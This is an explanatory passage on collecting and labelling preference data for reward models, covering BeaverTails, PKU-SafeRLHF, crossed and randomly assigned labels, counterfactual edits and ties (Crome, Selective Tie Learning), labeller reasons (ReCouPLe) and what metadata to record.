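Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the same responses, and believed they were the first to do so. They took red-teaming prompts from Anthropic's data and another collection, and had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, write several responses to each. Crowdworkers first checked each response, together with its prompt, against 14 categories of harm, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Workers then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, with the safety labels visible. The larger release has 361,903 compared pairs per objective.

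The helpfulness instructions told workers to ignore law and morality. If a prompt asked for a plan to commit a crime, the more detailed and practical response counted as more helpful. HH-RLHF lacks judgments of this kind.

For the first two weeks, workers judged safety and ranked the responses in a single step. Workers and researchers disagreed so often about what makes a reply to a harmful prompt harmless that much of the ranking data was unusable. Splitting the task into two stages raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. Even then, workers agreed with one another on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, compared with 82% of safety labels.

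By the same rough calculation as for GPT-3.5's labels, a single helpfulness judgment would be right about 75% of the time, and the majority vote of three independent judgments would be right about 84% of the time. A builder might therefore pay for one judgment per training pair and three per test pair.

BeaverTails also shows why the match rate is not enough to describe a data set. Half of its rankings are crossed, so its match rate is 0.5, but it was built from red-teaming prompts and has no ordinary ones. A builder should count the examples in all four combinations of prompt type and objective. Adding the helpful part of HH-RLHF would fill a third combination, but harmlessness judgments of ordinary prompts would still be missing. To predict those, the builder would have to assume that switching objectives changes preferences in the same way for both prompt types. The two collections also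 used different language models, workers and instructions, and a reward model could use those differences to distinguish the prompt types.

The safety labels are useful for harm scores because they vary *within* one prompt type. Of the responses to red-teaming prompts, 45% are safe and 55% unsafe, so a classifier can't predict the labels just by recognising the prompt type. Adding harmless examples from a collection of everyday instructions would make that shortcut work again, unless the builder also added harmful responses to everyday requests. The labels describe responses in context, so they are the wrong target for a probe that should detect harmful *requests*. Such a probe needs hard negatives instead.

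A safety label can't replace a helpfulness judgment either. When Chehbouni and colleagues ran a classifier on the BeaverTails conversations labelled harmless, it marked 19% of them as unhelpful. But workers could see the safety labels while ranking helpfulness, so the labels may have influenced their rankings. Having different people judge each objective without seeing the other's labels would prevent this.

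Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a successor to BeaverTails, compared separate judgments with a single overall judgment that weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. They fine-tuned three language models on each kind of data and measured how often the result beat the model they started from:

| Starting model | Helpfulness, single judgment | Helpfulness, separate judgments | Harmlessness, single judgment | Harmlessness, separate judgments |
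|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgments did better in every case, but some of the improvement may come from the training method, which also differed. With separate judgments, the researchers trained one model of helpfulness and another of harm, and limited harm while increasing helpfulness. The data set also has the same gap as BeaverTails, because language models wrote more than three quarters of its prompts to fit categories of harm.

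### Assigning prompts at random

Crossed labelling doesn't remove confounding if one group of people judges all the red-teaming prompts and another judges all the ordinary ones, because the groups may differ in taste or expertise even when they follow the same instructions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore regard random allocation of prompts and responses across a representative population as the gold standard. To collect data like HH-RLHF this way, a builder would pool all the prompts and all the workers, then draw a worker and an objective at random for each pair of responses.

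With a budget of 30,000 judgments, the builder could have workers judge 15,000 pairs under both objectives or 30,000 pairs under one objective each. Judging each pair under both objectives shows directly where they conflict, but covers half as many pairs. A sensible compromise is to judge training pairs under one objective and test pairs under both.

Random assignment doesn't settle disagreements between labellers or separate features that occur together in the texts. With a narrow pool of labellers, it also reveals only that pool's preferences. BeaverTails acknowledges that its 70 workers had similar cultural backgrounds.

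Assigning prompts at random can also create a new problem: workers have to guess what a stranger wanted, whereas people who write their own prompts know. A lay reader may also be unable to tell which of two answers to a specialist's question is correct. The builder can handle this by recording workers' expertise and randomly assigning each prompt only among people able to judge it. The resulting score represents only those people, not everyone who might use the system.

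### How many crossed examples to buy

The match-rate experiment on HH-RLHF gives a rough idea of what crossed examples are worth. Every training set had 30,000 examples, so each crossed example replaced a matched one. The table shows how many percentage points each of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models gained on crossed test examples, compared with having no crossed examples in training:

| Crossed training examples | Match rate (ρ) | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
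|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.9 | +1.0 | +2.5 | +5.4 |
| 6,000 | 0.8 | +1.8 | +4.8 | +7.8 |
| 9,000 | 0.7 | +3.5 | +6.8 | +8.8 |
| 12,000 | 0.6 | +4.7 | +8.6 | +9.5 |
| 15,000 | 0.5 | +5.1 | +9.1 | +10.2 |

The Adversarial model, whose encoder learns to hide the objective, made more than half of its total gain with the first 3,000 crossed examples, while Base made only a fifth. With those 3,000, the Adversarial model was right on 58.9% of crossed test examples, slightly more than Multihead with 6,000 (58.6%) or Base with 9,000 (58.4%). But it was the worst of the three with no crossed labels, so better data and a better method help more together than separately.

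The right number of crossed training examples also depends on how often crossed cases occur in use. If half of all cases are crossed, the Adversarial model's average accuracy is 61.0% with no crossed training examples, 63.7% with 3,000 and 65.0% with 9,000, and it hardly changes after that. If only a tenth are crossed, accuracy peaks at 67.5% with 3,000 crossed examples and falls to 66.0% with 15,000, because too few matched examples remain in the training data.

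These figures come from small networks on fixed representations, and GPT-3.5 supplied the crossed labels. A builder who already has 30,000 matched examples would keep them all when adding crossed ones, so the loss on matched cases might be smaller. The builder could reasonably start with a few thousand human labels, measure the gain, and then decide whether to buy more.

### Editing one attribute at a time

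Crossed labels don't separate features of a *response* that occur together. To separate these, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, so that the choice between them shows that feature's effect.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use a language model to do this automatically. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

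1. The language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, changing as little else as possible. The edit determines the label: an improved answer beats the original, and the original beats a degraded one.
3. The builder attaches an unrelated question to pairs of answers, both original and edited. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the label is a tie.
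4. The builder keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on them together with the original data.

For a tie with a reward difference of $\Delta$, the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

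The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench. The table shows results for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with the Bradley-Terry formula. RRM is an earlier method that also adds synthetic comparisons.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.3% | 97.2% | 96.3% |
| Hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |
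| Reasoning | 91.2% | 94.4% | 95.7% |
| Average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |

Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from safety, and Crome did worse than RRM on hard chat. A version of Crome that takes both responses as input together had a larger average advantage of 5.3 points. That version also beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

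One objection is that language models rarely change just one thing when they edit an answer. An edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer, and the reward model could then learn to reward length. Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that editing a quality attribute never changes a spurious one, but they acknowledge elsewhere that it can.

The ties partly solve this problem. The longer, clearer answer is paired with the original again, but under an unrelated question, where the extra length should not count in its favour. Every version of Crome with ties did better than the version without them. Ties that used unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench, while ties made by rewriting the worse answer to match the better one in quality worked best on the test with reworded inputs.

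Pairing two answers with an unrelated question doesn't make them equally harmless. Instructions for making a weapon are still dangerous when the question is about pasta, so they should not be labelled as tied with a harmless answer when training a harmlessness score. Crome's safety results improved despite such ties, but a builder with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness should use them only for helpfulness.

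Crome edits answers, so it doesn't directly address prompt type. A builder could address it by rewriting the prompt, for example by turning a plain request into a role-play with the same goal, and penalising any change in the reward *difference* between the same two responses. A harm score rates one text at a time, so the builder could require the score itself to stay the same. Keeping the form of the request but making its goal innocent should lower the harm score. People would have to check that each rewrite preserved or changed the goal as intended.

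### Choosing which ties to use

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) studies which ties, or pairs of equally good responses, are most useful. Collecting more ordinary comparisons may not remove a model's reliance on a spurious feature. If preferred responses contain more emojis on average, or if emojis tend to accompany better answers, a model can predict the choices better by counting emojis, however large the sample. Training on ties whose responses contain different numbers of emojis counteracts this reliance.

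A tie affects training only if the model gives the two responses different rewards. Let $m$ be that difference. In a simple linear model, and if the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern as in the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m \tanh(m/2)$$

By this formula, a tie with a reward difference of 2 is worth about 76 times as much as one with a difference of 0.2. The builder can therefore keep the ties with the largest differences, and only needs to run the model on every available tie to find them.

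The researchers tested this rule by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter language model on two tasks. In one, the model recommended hotels, and irrelevant details such as the age of the building were correlated with the right choice. In the other, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis. The test data reversed both correlations. In the hotel task, a model trained with 500 ties chosen by the rule was right 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for one trained with 500 random ties. Even 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In the emoji task, the model was right 68.4% of the time with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

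In the experiments, the researchers could construct ties almost perfectly by swapping fields in a hotel's profile or deleting emojis. Edits by a language model are less reliable, and the selection rule could make this worse. If a rewrite accidentally introduces an error, a good reward model will score it much lower than the original. The rule will then select the faulty tie because the score difference is large, and training on it teaches the model to ignore errors. The selected ties are few enough for people to check, and a builder should have them checked before training.

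### Asking labellers for reasons

Labellers can also explain their choices. If a labeller rejects a response because it would help a thief, they were probably judging harmlessness, even if nobody recorded the objective. Their explanation also identifies a feature of the response that affected their choice.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* uses reasons more directly, in a method called ReCouPLe. A language encoder turns a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a vector $\psi$. The reward model computes another vector $\varphi$ for a robot's behaviour, and the method extracts the part of it that lies along the reason:

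$$\varphi_{\parallel} = \frac{\varphi^{\top}\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi$$

Training requires this part of the vector to predict the preference. In the stricter of two versions, the rest must contribute equally to the rewards of both behaviours, so it can't explain the preference.

The main test used the simulated tasks in which a robot must handle the larger of two cubes and colour is a misleading cue. The table shows the accuracy of models trained jointly on several tasks, after the researchers swapped the colours:

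| Test | Without reasons | With reasons (strict version) |
|---|---|---|
| Picking, two training tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Average of four tasks | 86% | 88% |
| Average of four tasks, from camera images | 71% | 99% |

Reasons helped less when four tasks already separated size from colour, unless the model worked from images. They also helped little when a model used them only for an additional task, predicting preferences from the reason. That model scored 62% on picking, barely above the model without reasons. Labellers may not need to explain every choice, since ReCouPLe still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

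These results may not carry over to people judging text. A program generated the preferences and reasons, and in the cube tasks the reason was always correct and always the same. People may prefer a response for several reasons at once, or give a reason that sounds respectable but did not influence them. Reasons also can't replace missing judgments, because someone who judges only the helpfulness of recipes will never explain what makes instructions for a crime more or less useful.

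### When choices alone cannot reveal a bias

A record of choices may not show whether people like something or merely misjudge it. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from whether each choice succeeds, while an observer sees only the choices.

Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and the user recognises 90% of successes but mistakes 30% of failures for successes. To the user, the options then seem to succeed 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 78% and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 54% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates would behave exactly the same way, if both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. No method based only on the choices can distinguish the two users better than guessing, however long the record.

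Intervention can reveal a different bias, confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more they expect good ones. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who started out confident enough keeps choosing it. The researchers prove that, under their model of the bias, a long enough run of failures can distinguish the two with any desired reliability. In one simulation, 16 forced failures separated them well.

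The same test can fail for the fixed bias in the earlier example. If the user sometimes misses a success but never mistakes a failure for one, forced failures give no information about the bias. It is also unknown whether passive observation could identify confirmation bias.

The theorems concern repeated choices with outcomes, so they don't apply directly to comparisons of text. But they are a reason to be cautious about treating clicks and upvotes as evidence of what users want. Biechy and colleagues oppose inventing outcomes for real users and recommend low-stakes tests in which people consent and can verify the evidence. A builder could follow this advice by showing labellers a fact-check after they choose and asking them to choose again. If many change their choice, the original labels partly reflected mistakes about accuracy.

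### What to record for each example

Most of the following information is easy to save during collection and hard to reconstruct later.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Objective, with the exact instructions | Allows separate predictions for each objective |
| Prompt type, judged separately from the objective | Shows which combinations are missing |
| Who wrote the prompt, and how it reached the labeller | Distinguishes random assignment from self-selection |
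| Probability of assigning this pair and objective to this labeller | Allows reweighting if the probabilities were unequal |
| Anonymous labeller ID, group and relevant expertise | Reveals differences between labellers |
| The full text shown, including the order of the responses | Allows checks for a preference for the first response |
| Model and settings that produced each response | Reveals differences in quality between sources |
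| Choice, confidence and ties, including records later excluded | Shows whether filtering changed the sample |
| For harm labels: whether they describe the request, response or outcome, and how severe the harm is | Prevents a score from mixing targets |
| Whether a person or a model supplied the label | Separates preferences from a labelling model's habits |
| The labeller's reason, for at least a sample | Helps identify unrecorded objectives and relevant features |
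| For edits: the original text, intended change, editor and result of any check | Makes faulty edits traceable |
| Conversation ID and links to near-duplicates | Keeps related examples out of both training and test sets |
| Collection date and round | Provides possible environments for invariance methods |
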